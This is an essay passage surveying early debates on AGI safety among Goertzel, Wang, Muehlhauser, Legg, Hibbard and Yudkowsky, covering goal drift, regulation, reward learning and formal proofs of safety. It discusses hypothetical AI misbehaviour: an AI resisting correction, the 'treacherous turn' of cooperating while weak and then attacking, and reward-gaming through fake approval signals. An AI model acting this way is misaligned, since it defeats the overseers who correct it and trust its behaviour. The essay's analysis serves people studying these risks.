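| Procedural (skills) | Good habits | The system builds new behaviour using what it did before in similar situations |
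| Attentional (what to notice) | Noticing when ethics matters | Slowly fading records of what deserved attention may help good early lessons resist bad later ones |
| Intentional (goals) | Asking whether an end justifies the means | The system holds explicit goals in logical form and implicit ones as habitual patterns of activity |

Next, teachers would fill these memories in stages, following a theory that Goertzel and Bugaj had presented at AGI-08. A pre-ethical mind feels occasional empathy but has no consistent regard for others. A conventional mind appreciates the Golden Rule, fairness, and law and order. A mature mind uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar people and to decide when empathy is a bad guide. An enlightened mind gives up moral certainty and is open to changing even its deepest beliefs.

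Goertzel and Pitt saw little use in explaining abstract justice to an AGI that had not yet learned to share. They wanted teachers to follow their own rules, since the pupil would be watching, and to give reasons when they praised or scolded. In OpenCog, a human player would teach a game character in a shared virtual world, and the character would also see how the teacher dealt with other people and AGIs. Teaching would at first be separate for each game world and robot body, until the system had enough experience to work out what the lessons had in common.

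Goertzel and Pitt next proposed giving an AGI stable goals, which fits awkwardly with keeping it open to changing its deepest beliefs. They wanted its goal system to depart from the human model because people drop goals, hold conflicting ones and often misunderstand what they are pursuing, and those with unchecked power often abuse it. Human empathy also develops partly from things a robot lacks, such as a parent's touch in infancy, so a machine with a copy of human motivation might not behave well.

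Goertzel and Pitt recommended a hierarchy of goals. Programmers would write one or more top goals, and the system would derive subgoals from them, perhaps with guidance from teachers. Explicit pursuit of these goals would control much of the system's activity, but not all, and the system could check its spontaneous behaviour for predicted harm to its goals. To make a top goal stable, designers would embed it in a network of related concepts, so that if the system lost the goal, those concepts might still influence its behaviour in much the same way. One top goal would be to understand the other top goals better, which would help the system balance them when they conflicted. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that none of this ensures that a system will pursue the goals its programmers wrote.

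In 2012, more than a year after Goertzel called for experiments on the ethics of early systems, his own OpenCog project was still a long way from running them. Its game characters had top goals such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty about their world and seeking company, all from Dietrich Dörner's theory of motivation. Goertzel and Pitt said they had not chosen any of these goals, even the social ones, to promote friendliness, and were mainly studying how the drives interacted.

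The fourth proposal was to keep early self-improvement slow and involve people in it. Goertzel and Pitt thought an AGI would be less likely to go wrong if it did not rewrite itself in isolation. They would give it a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AGIs about its changes, which would probably also slow its self-improvement. They remarked that this was almost the opposite of confining an AI. Yudkowsky's 2001 plan, as Goertzel described it, was to keep a young AI away from the outside world until it understood Friendliness well enough. The weakness of Goertzel and Pitt's proposal is that an AGI able to rewrite its goals could also rewrite its motive to consult, so the safeguard works only if that motive survives the AGI's changes to itself.

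Two more proposals concern whose values the AGI should learn. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to link it closely to the "global brain", the combined system of people, computers and the internet. Many people could teach it at once by meeting its characters in virtual worlds, and it could give more weight to people whom other players often sought out. Researchers could also learn what people value from surveys and social media, and use the results to help set the AGI's top goals.

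People online tend to talk briefly, and to those who already agree with them. Goertzel and Pitt therefore wanted software for long conversations between opponents. They modelled it on a method used to help end apartheid peacefully in South Africa, in which participants with conflicting views explore possible futures together in detail. They hoped participants would reach a new position, rather than an average of the existing ones, that each side would accept as keeping enough of the essence of its own. In Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a specialised program works out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt thought people should work this out themselves, and that software to help them would be much easier to build than such a program.

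They also wanted a community of AGIs with similar ethics, so that the others could correct any member that began to go wrong. The members would need to understand one another's thoughts, but Psynese, the translation mechanism planned for OpenCog, did not yet exist. Their eighth proposal was to advance AGI software and ethical theory together, slowly enough for researchers to revise both at each stage as evidence came in.

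A fast takeoff would defeat much of this, because people could not keep up with an AGI's consultations and researchers would have no time to revise their theories. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that a community of AGIs offers no protection if one member takes off alone, though they thought that member might struggle to seize the others' resources. They did not think anyone could quantify how much the proposals would improve the odds.

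### Wang's argument from limited knowledge

Wang made a more general argument in his April 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, starting from his definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. On this view, an intelligent system never knows everything relevant to a problem and never has time to consider everything it does know. It makes the best use it can of what it has and learns from what happens. By this definition, Hutter's AIXI is not intelligent, since it does not work under these limits, and neither is an ordinary computer program.

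Wang inferred from this that an AGI's goals will drift. Suppose developers tell an AGI to keep an elderly man healthy. It can't act on this goal directly, so it uses its beliefs to derive other goals, such as getting him to walk every day and keeping visitors away in winter. Its beliefs come from limited experience and some are wrong, so the derived goals are not logical consequences of the original one and may conflict with it. It might keep visitors away even when loneliness is making him ill. Wang did not think drift was necessarily bad, and remarked that people's humanity does not follow logically from their biology either.

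If experience shapes goals, two AGIs with the same design and the same initial goals can end up with very different goals. Wang therefore called the design "morally neutral" and thought that controlling an AGI's morality mainly meant controlling its experience, especially in its early years, which is what he meant by education. He compared the demand for a safe design to requiring parents to give birth only to babies who will never become criminals.

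He did not think education could guarantee safety. Nobody can control everything a system experiences, and even an AGI with good goals can do damage out of ignorance in a new situation. If its makers fixed its goals, knowledge and resources, they might be able to guarantee its safety, but the result would be an ordinary, unintelligent computer.

Wang saw no chance of making an AGI safe before knowing how to build one, because a theory of education has to explain how particular experiences change the pupil, and that depends on how the pupil's mind works. He expected researchers to learn most of what they needed from "baby AGIs", much as many parents learn to raise children by raising them.

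Wang's position goes further than Goertzel's did in 2012. Goertzel and Pitt relied on a well-designed hierarchy to keep an AGI's top goals fairly stable, but Wang thought such goals would lose influence as the system learned.

### Muehlhauser's replies and the problem of parenting

Muehlhauser accepted that experience would change an AGI's instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to something else. But he thought an advanced AGI would protect its final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. He took his reason from Bostrom, and it was much like Yudkowsky's reason for refusing a pill that would make him enjoy murder. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to finish *Super Mario Bros.* within 30 minutes, Muehlhauser said, people could be fairly confident it would do so, even if they couldn't predict its moves. The danger was that nobody knew how to give such a machine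 the goals people want it to have.

Wang did not answer this directly. The next day he wrote that both sides had made their beliefs clear, and the dialogue ended. His earlier remarks suggest a possible answer. Muehlhauser thought his definition of AGI also covered Wang's kind of system, but Wang replied that AIXI and his own system, NARS, are so different that conclusions about one rarely apply to the other. Bostrom's argument assumes an agent that can distinguish its final goals from its other goals and plan to preserve them, while Wang was describing systems in which goals compete and the original ones can be overridden.

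Both possibilities are a problem for anyone teaching an AGI. If Muehlhauser is right, the AGI will resist correction once it can defend its goals, so its education has to succeed before then. If Wang is right, the AGI remains teachable, but the effects of a good education may fade as the system encounters situations its teachers never planned for.

Muehlhauser also disputed that safety research had to wait. People can't tell an AGI to do what they want partly because they don't know what they want, and philosophers and computer scientists could work on this without an AGI. He gave Wang a list of open problems, most of which he thought were of this kind. So some useful work can start early, but Wang could still say that knowing what people want isn't enough to know how to give a particular learning system the same goals.

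Wang said that only more research on all related topics could make AGI safer. Muehlhauser asked whether this applied to every subject, and whether people should try to make H5N1 bird flu even deadlier for the sake of safety. Wang did not address the comparison, but replied that nobody had the evidence to ask AGI researchers to slow down.

Readers of the dialogue criticized the analogy with children. One wrote that people are terrible at educating children, who "routinely grow up to be awful people", and that an AGI would also lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make most adults predictable. This reader thought Wang might well be right about education, and that if so, building an AGI sounded deeply irresponsible. Wang's argument gave people a reason not to fund safety research but no reason to keep funding capability research.

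Another reader answered that most children grow up to be average people rather than Genghis Khan, and that an AGI only has to turn out as well as they do. Someone then asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. The reply was that people do not generally fear the very intelligent, but even the cleverest person lives among others who can resist them, and a superintelligence might not.

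A reader offered a better defence of Wang, pointing out that people can control an AGI's development far more closely than a child's. Researchers could, for example, copy a young AGI, teach the copies differently and compare the results. They would probably learn a great deal about raising young AGIs. But they would still have to find out whether the lessons last once the AGI is more capable than its teachers, and they could not safely repeat that test.

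### Goertzel's reply to Bostrom

Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, conceded more to the other side than he had before. He summarised Bostrom and Yudkowsky's shared position as six claims. He tended to agree that superintelligence is possible, that self-improving machines are a likely route to it, that their course will be very hard to predict, and that a freely self-modifying AGI with human-friendly goals will probably end up with different ones. He partly agreed that its later goals would have little in common with human values. He mostly rejected the sixth claim, that humanity would quite likely die out as a result.

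One of Goertzel's reasons was his old reply about random minds, which he now extended to the descendants of the first AGIs. Another concerned the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel answered that thermodynamics also allows, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao. He wanted to know which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have in practice.

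Goertzel had argued about this with Muehlhauser in January 2012, when he called turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse a "stupid" goal and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that the goal is stupid only by human standards, and that a machine with that goal would be acting intelligently in pursuing it. Goertzel is right that a goal can be possible without being likely. But he had no evidence about the goals of superintelligent minds either, and his finding a goal absurd reflects human standards more than what a machine would pursue.

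In the review, Goertzel also answers the argument that an AGI would guard its final goals. He imagined AGIs competing for power. One that insists on keeping its goals can build only successors that share them, while one that doesn't care can build whatever works best, so he expected the second to win. This is a reasonable objection to Bostrom, but it also weakens Goertzel's own programme, because an AGI that insisted on keeping the benevolent values its teachers gave it would be at the same disadvantage.

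Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough. Goertzel suggested studying this in AIs below human level, to find out when it happens and whether a good relationship with their creators makes it less likely. This applied his 2010 programme to a specific danger, but after five years he was still proposing such experiments and had no results to report in the review.

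His view of goals had moved towards Wang's. In 2012 he and Pitt had wanted stable top goals, but now he wrote that OpenCog's initial goals might only help its intelligence get started, and that superintelligent AGIs would probably leave their explicit goals behind. He drew on "open-ended intelligence", a concept from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, who describe intelligence as a process of growth that no preset goal directs or limits. Goertzel thought people should try to take part in this growth and stop looking for permanent goals. By his own account, his case for going ahead was an intuition that AGI was more likely to do good than harm, which he could not prove and nobody else could disprove.

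### Goertzel in 2025 and 2026

Goertzel's *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* used much the same arguments against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in October 2025. Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky had visited Webmind in 2000 to urge its staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety, and had also shown him a programming language that Yudkowsky was developing to create AGI. Goertzel agreed that nobody can rule out human extinction but objected, as in 2010, to concluding from this that extinction is nearly certain. He wrote that people will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and a purpose of serving at least some humans.

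This time he offered some evidence that intelligence and values go together. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals. Developers can also use training to influence how large language models behave, which he took as a hint that machines can learn values.

Neither piece of evidence is strong. Mammals evolved to care for their young, and an AGI has no such history. Even the most intelligent mammal's compassion can be limited. Goertzel himself had hoped in 2002 that AGIs would not come to feel about people as most people feel about cows and sheep. The evidence from language models is weak because good behaviour in training does not establish which goals a model has, as Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued.

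One reader also noticed that the book's claim covers only superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel does not think larger language models will become AGI, and he is building a different system, Hyperon, that he wants to be capable of self-understanding, deep reflection and moral agency. He said this would make a good outcome more likely but could not guarantee one. He also wanted many people to share in governing AGI, and he thought job losses and political unrest during the transition might give early AGIs a terrible environment to grow up in. He still believed the most important work was to raise them well. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates on AI risk, argued with him at length and titled one part of the recording "Alignment Is Just Good Parenting".

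In September 2026 Amodei called on the leading AI companies to slow improvements to their models. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) again called the book's thesis "extremely incorrect", but he found much of what the worried developers were saying reasonable, including that the risks were real and that people were proceeding without adequate care. He also thought their worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism. He doubted that putting AGI in the right hands would solve the problem, because he sees evil as an imbalance that any person, company or AI can fall into.

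In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel works towards a rigorous argument that an AGI built on Hyperon would avoid catastrophe. The argument has seven steps, which he calls "hinges".

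## Two other views: back several teams, or put the work under public control

Shane Legg and Bill Hibbard also thought AGI could end in disaster, but neither expected the Singularity Institute to prevent this by completing a safety proof before someone else built AGI. Legg wanted to fund several teams and make the leading one as safe as possible. Hibbard wanted governments to regulate the work, because he expected private builders to compromise on safety or to use AGI to dominate everyone else.

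### Legg's plan to fund several teams

Legg described his plan in an August 2009 blog post called "Funding safe AGI", the year before he co-founded DeepMind. He wrote that, from the outside, the Institute seemed to think AGI was so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system could be safe. He thought that "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" would almost certainly fail.

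He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm. It would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones with new ideas. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about AGI safety. When one team began to make serious progress, the organisation would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

In 2009 nobody could tell which approach to AGI would work, so an organisation that backed several had a better chance of owning the one that did. Legg thought that not knowing what the successful design would look like also limited what safety researchers could do in advance. He had argued in 2006 that a safety proof was impossible, and in a 2011 interview he described "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he expected any abstract analysis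 of its safety to be very shaky.

In the same interview, he called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate.

The plan's weak point is timing, because the organisation has to notice serious progress early enough and then persuade its most successful team to slow down just as that team gets ahead. The organisation has no power over teams it does not fund, including those it has dropped. Funding several teams would also probably bring AGI sooner, leaving less time for the background work on safety.

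### The 2008 exchange with Nesov and Yudkowsky

Legg had made much of this argument a year earlier on Overcoming Bias, in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He argued there that Friendliness would take longer to solve than AGI, and Vladimir Nesov replied that speed is pointless without a good plan. Nesov argued so much like Yudkowsky that two readers mistook one of his later comments for Yudkowsky's.

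Yudkowsky also replied to Legg that designers could not add "do the right thing" to a finished AI as a module, because that phrase described what the whole system had to be. He therefore saw research on Friendliness as AGI research that ruled out a large share of the possible designs as unstable.

Legg thought this strengthened his case. The Institute was one small group among many, and it was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. It was unlikely to finish first, and if it didn't, its work was unlikely to affect the future. Most AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of AGI safety was "nuts", even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose builders had never considered safety. He wanted to "maximise the safety of the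 first powerful AGI", since that was probably the one that would matter.

Nesov answered that he was not asking for certainty. He would count a plan known to have a 1% chance of success as a design for Friendly AI, though perhaps not a very good one, and he would use it if doom were otherwise 99.9% likely. He objected that people who promised to do their best had no grounds for believing their plans had even that chance. He compared them to someone who has found 100 bits of a 150-bit key and hopes to find ten more at the last minute. Finding those ten would make a random guess at the rest a thousand times more likely to succeed, raising the odds from about one in 10^15 to about one in 10^12, but the guess would still almost certainly fail.

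The comparison with a key works only if safety is all or nothing. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, thought it more likely that outcomes would vary in how good they were. If a partly safe design can lead to a tolerable result, or leave people able to correct it, then Legg's last-minute improvements are worth having. Nesov expected all or nothing because human morality is too complicated for a machine to match by luck. That is a reason to think few designs would be safe, but it does not show that every design that falls slightly short would be fatal.

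Other readers looked for a middle position. Carl Shulman accepted that it can make sense to cut back on precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but warned that people apply this reasoning in a biased way. Yvain suggested that a careful team should keep researching Friendliness until the last moment when it could still win.

Legg finally asked Nesov for one concrete case in which he would not want to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* records that Nesov then partly conceded. He saw nothing wrong with working on safety if that meant halting the deployment of an AGI and developing a Friendly one from its design. He added that persuading the likely winner to let a safety team do this would in effect convert the winner's project. This is close to the plan Legg published the following year, but it doesn't explain why the winner would agree to stop.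 A parent organisation that funded the winner would at least have had some means of insisting that it stop.

Yudkowsky had stopped trying to build an AGI once he understood the problem, and he hoped that anyone clever enough to succeed would see the danger too. He called this "the last thread on which our doom now hangs". A reader later objected that very intelligent people, such as oil company executives, may accept large risks to others, and that institutions can push their members to act against their own values.

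### The Halloween Scenario

On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk on machine superintelligence to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described the last of its 43 slides, which made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

- Desktop computers that perform 10^15 calculations a second would be widely available.
- AI researchers would have powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks, a type of neural network with many layers.
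- Scientists would understand fairly well how the brain does reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards and punishments.

Legg concluded that many groups would be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain. Some would get promising results and gain access to supercomputers, which would be about a thousand times faster than desktops. Wood thought superintelligence might then appear suddenly, when somebody moved an almost human-level program from a desktop to a supercomputer. Legg expected that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

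Wood considered two responses. Researchers could move from AGI to Friendly AI, but this seemed very hard to arrange because they worked independently in many parts of the world. Or people could look for reasons to think AGI was further away, which Wood called reckless given the progress under way. The scenario is also a problem for Legg's own funding plan, because no single organisation could own all the groups involved.

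Two months later, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that 2025 was the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, with an average estimate of 2028 and a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He expected that computing power would stop being the obstacle and that the main question would be whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Shulman asked how he could be so confident when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that the ones he had asked gave similar answers, though he admitted that his sample was probably biased.

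He has hardly changed his forecast since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that by "minimal AGI" he means a system able to do the mental tasks most people typically do, and that he expects one covering the whole range of human thought three to six years later. He was right that many groups would get striking results by running neural networks on enormous computers, and that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s. But the leading systems learned largely from text and owe less to neuroscience than he expected.

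### What DeepMind kept of the plan

Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought the company in 2014. In Legg's own comparison, DeepMind was one of the horses, not the organisation that would bet on several. Investors have since backed many rival teams, but these teams have no common parent that could drop one of them or tell the leader to stop and work on safety.

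DeepMind kept more of the rest of the plan, doing safety research while it built more capable systems. In April 2025 it published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper covers harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, and sorts them into misuse by people, misalignment of the AI's own goals, mistakes, and structural risks. It focuses on technical solutions to misuse and misalignment.

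DeepMind proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to make the model itself safe, for example through amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not easily judge alone. The second is to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, using monitoring and access controls as a security team would. The paper also briefly outlines how developers could combine these measures into a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use.

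This is much closer to Legg's position in 2008 than to Yudkowsky's. DeepMind wants to reduce the risk from the kind of system it is already building, without waiting for a proof. In 2001, Yudkowsky had ruled out relying on controls like these, telling designers to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. A safety case can also fall well short of what Nesov wanted. It may rest on tests of today's models, but he wanted grounds for believing that a plan would work on a far more capable one.

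Legg's plan did not specify how much progress should trigger the serious work on safety, but DeepMind has since tried to. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, is a set of protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. It relies on critical capability levels, at which a model may pose severe risks if nobody takes measures against them. The company tests for these levels and prepares measures for when a model reaches one. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safety and security measures earlier, as part of normal development.

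The framework came late by the standard of the 2009 plan. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates the first version to May 2024, fourteen years after the company began, and lists three revisions over the next two years. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the latest revision an improvement, especially for its stricter security standard and new "tracked" capability levels. But it calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

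In Legg's plan, the organisation that decided when to turn to safety was separate from the leading team. DeepMind both builds the systems and makes that decision, and it competes with companies that may not stop when it does. His plan assumed that somebody had authority over the leading team, and only a government is likely to have that authority over several large companies.

### Hibbard's three policies

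In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Hibbard (2003) named three policies that a country could adopt towards AI. It could prohibit AI, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in *Wired* in 2000; allow it without regulation, which Hibbard took to be the view of the Singularity Institute and most of the list's members; or allow it and regulate it.

He thought a ban was politically unlikely because people would want the wealth and freedom from work that AI could bring, and they would never agree on where to stop. He also thought it was technically impossible, because outlaws could build AI unless the whole world gave up technological progress.

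He thought unregulated AI was both dangerous and politically impossible. Rich and powerful institutions would have motives to build unsafe machines, and even well-meaning ones might make a fatal compromise for slightly selfish reasons. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, which is as pessimistic as anything in the Scary Idea. But he expected voters to reject unregulated AI, as they would unregulated nuclear power, because they already feared AI because of science fiction and would be surprised by machines with real intelligence.

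That left regulation, which he called the best of a set of bad alternatives. But nothing in 2003 came close to real intelligence, so he thought rules would do more harm than good until some project made a breakthrough.

Hibbard answered the many objections that members of the list had raised. Some said officials were too stupid to understand an AI design. He replied that the scientists of the Manhattan Project had been government employees, and that in any case designers would have to satisfy regulators that their machines were safe, as the makers of other dangerous technologies do. Others feared that rules would hold back honest projects and let outlaws win. He replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections, and that the government might start its own project to build safe AI. With a federal budget of about $2.3 trillion, it could spend far more than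 any group in hiding.

His answer about foreign countries was weaker. He admitted that a country without regulation was "a disturbing problem", and could only hope that dictatorships would keep disappearing and that democracies, being richer, would build AGI first. Someone who does not share this hope has little reason to think national regulation would be enough.

Regulation also needs time. Goertzel had pointed out in the same discussion that Hibbard's safeguards suited a soft takeoff, while much of what the Institute wrote was about a hard one. Hibbard agreed that intelligence would eventually rise very fast, but only years or decades after the first intelligent machines. He thought those machines were probably decades away, because no AI project was making real progress on connecting words to experience. He wrote that a program cannot reason intelligently about horses unless it links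 the word to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He also expected a superintelligent machine to need a long period of learning before it had good judgement, as people do. If he was wrong about this delay, the public would have no time to demand regulation.

### Can a machine learn to value happiness?

Hibbard wanted regulators to check what an AI values, since nobody could trace its thoughts in detail. He had published his idea of good values in *Computer Graphics* in 2001. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic emotions, so that human happiness rewarded the machines and unhappiness punished them. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and would value that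 too. Hibbard described the result as "unconditional love for all humans".

In the draft of his chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky quoted this proposal as an example of a fatal mistake and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard complained in June 2006, in an email exchange sent to several mailing lists. He said that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with a failed neural network, and that a superintelligence would never mistake a microscopic smiley face for a person. Hibbard also said he had since changed his design.

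The failed network comes from a well-known story in which the US Army trained a program to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the program learned to detect the weather. The story may be a myth. The *'AI safety' tag* page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website lists his essay about it as "The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend". Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on whether the story is true, because he used it only to illustrate a general problem with learning from examples.

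Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied that an AI does not review its code and reject it if it does the wrong thing, because "the AI *is* the code". He argued that an early AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers never get a chance to teach it that such faces don't count. By the time it can make them, it is a superintelligence, and a vast number of smiley faces outweighs its makers' frowns.

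Six days later Yudkowsky explained the problem more exactly by distinguishing between telling things apart and classifying them. Any program can tell a photograph of a tank from a photograph of an empty forest, since the two files contain different numbers. But neither file contains information about which photograph the trainer wants the program to accept.

In his example, a machine is trained on three human smiles, which its teachers mark as good, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, which they mark as bad. It later encounters eighteen new things, including two human smiles, three tiny smiley faces, and some galaxies and nanofactories. One rule accepts only the two human smiles, and another also accepts the smiley faces. Both fit the training data perfectly, so no one can tell from the machine's behaviour in training which rule it has learned. There are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to sort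 the eighteen new things into good and bad, and the fifteen training examples do not logically exclude any of them. Greater intelligence does not help, because the missing information is about what the teachers meant.

In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) answered that people solve this problem all the time, since they agree well enough on what words like "human" mean to understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He thought it inconsistent to imagine a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a person from a smiley face. He also said that reinforcement learning was a general description of a problem that many algorithms might solve, so the faults of one algorithm did not count against it.

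In Hibbard's revised design, from 2004, one part of the machine would learn to recognise people and their happiness, earning rewards when the people it already recognised agreed with its judgements. Another part would learn how to act, earning rewards when the first part judged that people were happy. The recognition would keep changing as people changed, and Hibbard now rejected his earlier plan to hard-wire it. Developers of language models later adopted a broadly similar arrangement, in which one model learns to predict people's ratings and another learns to produce answers that the first model rates highly.

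Yudkowsky thought the revision did not solve the problem. A machine built to seek agreement might make tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!", and the designers would again have to explain why this doesn't count as agreement. The revised design is also partly circular, because if the machine once mistook the speakers for people, their agreement would confirm the mistake.

Hibbard was right that an intelligent machine could learn what people mean by "human" and "happy", and Yudkowsky had not denied it. Yudkowsky had asked whether the machine's rewards would follow that meaning or something that had only correlated with it in training. Hibbard's reply assumed that the machine would understand agreement with people in the right way. Hibbard also suggested refinements, such as giving dead people the lowest possible happiness score so that the machine would have no reason to kill the unhappy.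 Yudkowsky compared these to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. The refinements improve the statement of what the machine should value, but they do not help it learn which things in the world the statement refers to.

Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky offered a complete solution. Hibbard did not believe anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, so he thought making this "more likely" was about the best anyone could do. He said he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. Yudkowsky could not think of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct, apart from some standard mathematics.

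By 2012 Hibbard had revised his design again. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser he accepted that rewards sent to a machine from its surroundings cause problems, as other researchers had shown at the AGI conference the year before. In a new paper, *Model-based Utility Functions*, he proposed that a machine should rank outcomes using its own learned model of the world. Such a machine would gain less by faking a signal, because it would rank outcomes by what had happened to people according to its model. Yudkowsky's classification problem remains within the model, which still has to identify people and their wellbeing correctly.

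### The fear of AI that serves a few

Hibbard was confident that machines could learn human values, so he most feared a machine that would accurately learn the values of rich and powerful owners and then dominate everyone else for the owners' benefit. Such a machine would have no technical fault, and he told Muehlhauser that he thought the political problems of AI safety were harder than the technical ones.

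Muehlhauser replied that a machine could learn human values without being motivated to serve them. He compared building a first superintelligence with the right motives to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Hibbard answered that every reasonable person considers human extinction maximally bad, so an AI that combined people's values in any sensible way would avoid it. Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that many think human extinction would be better than the status quo if it came without much suffering. He added that a very powerful machine might take any written rule too literally. Hibbard softened "maximally" to "nearly maximal" badness, admitted that he had no proof, and attributed the disagreement to their different intuitions.

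He thought other experts played down the danger because they considered only an AI escaping human control, which they did not take seriously, and overlooked what a small group could do with an AI that obeyed them. He wanted the experts to tell the public about this, and hoped for a political movement like those for civil rights, consumer safety and arms control. The movement could build on existing worries about privacy and about workers whose skills automation had made obsolete. Muehlhauser doubted that the public could make wise decisions about something so complicated, but added that experts might do no better.

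One reader of the dialogue argued that an AI serving an exclusive club would not be so bad. Even if its owners cared so little about other people that the AI spent only 0.001% of its resources on them, the result would be 100,000 times worse than a fair outcome but still far better than extinction. The same reader thought such a project would struggle to get money and support, because people object to unfairness. Someone suggested replacing "AI project" with "company" in that argument, since companies routinely raise money for their owners' benefit, and the reader conceded the point.

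DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* does little to address this fear. It proposes preventing misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from "threat actors" through security, monitoring and restrictions on access. These measures may stop a terrorist or a thief, but they do not stop the company that owns the system or a government that controls the company. They could also make Hibbard's problem worse by keeping the most powerful models in fewer hands.

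## Could the safety of a general system be proved?

Yudkowsky wanted a mathematical proof of safety because tiny risks add up when an AI rewrites itself thousands of times. Legg and Goertzel replied that nobody could produce one, and Wang said nothing could guarantee the safety of a system that learns from experience. These objections variously concern mathematics itself, the meaning of "safe", and how well people understand the physical world.

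### What a proof about a program covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. In *Formal Verification of Functional Programs*, Goertzel (2005) explained the idea to the SL4 mailing list using Programatica, a tool for programs written in Haskell. Programatica accepted three kinds of evidence for a claim about a program: the programmer's word, test results, and a formal proof. Unlike tests, which cover only the inputs that somebody tried, a proof can cover every possible input.

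Suppose a hospital pump may give a patient at most 50 units of a drug in a day. It begins the day with `remaining` set to 50, and every hour it receives a request and runs this program:

```
if request < 0:                 dose = 0
else if request > remaining:    dose = remaining
else:                           dose = request
remaining = remaining - dose
```

The specification is that the day's doses never add up to more than 50. If each request is a whole number from 0 to 100, there are 101^24 possible days, or about 10^48, so nobody could test them all.

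The proof is short. At the start of the day, the total dose given is 0 and `remaining` is 50, so their sum is 50. Each hour, whichever of the three branches the program takes, it chooses a dose between 0 and `remaining` and subtracts it from `remaining`, which therefore cannot fall below 0. The total dose rises by the same amount, so the sum is still 50 after any number of hours. Since `remaining` is never negative, the total dose can never exceed 50.

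The proof does not depend on what the requests are, so it covers every possible sequence, including one from a faulty or malicious sender. For longer programs, engineers write the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker confirms each step.

### Three things a safety proof would need

The proof about the pump does not show that 50 units is a safe limit for a small child, or that the valve releases the dose the program specifies. To prove that the pump never harms a patient, an engineer would also need a precise definition of harm and a model of the valve and the patient's body.

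Goertzel and Pitt made a similar list for AGI in 2012. They expected a safety proof to require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would need a formal definition of Friendliness, although moral philosophers had long struggled to formalise morality. Unless the proof held in every possible environment, it would also need a formal description of the physical world, and physicists have no complete and consistent theory of it.

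Even a valid proof of safety can fail to protect people if its definition of "safe" is wrong or the machine works differently from the model used in the proof. In his 2010 IEET post, Goertzel complained that people who demanded a "provably" safe AGI rarely explained what they meant. He suggested that the term might mean an AGI whose safety follows from mathematics plus assumptions that some responsible party considers reasonable. He asked whether that party would be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the Singularity Institute itself.

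### Legg's argument from incompleteness

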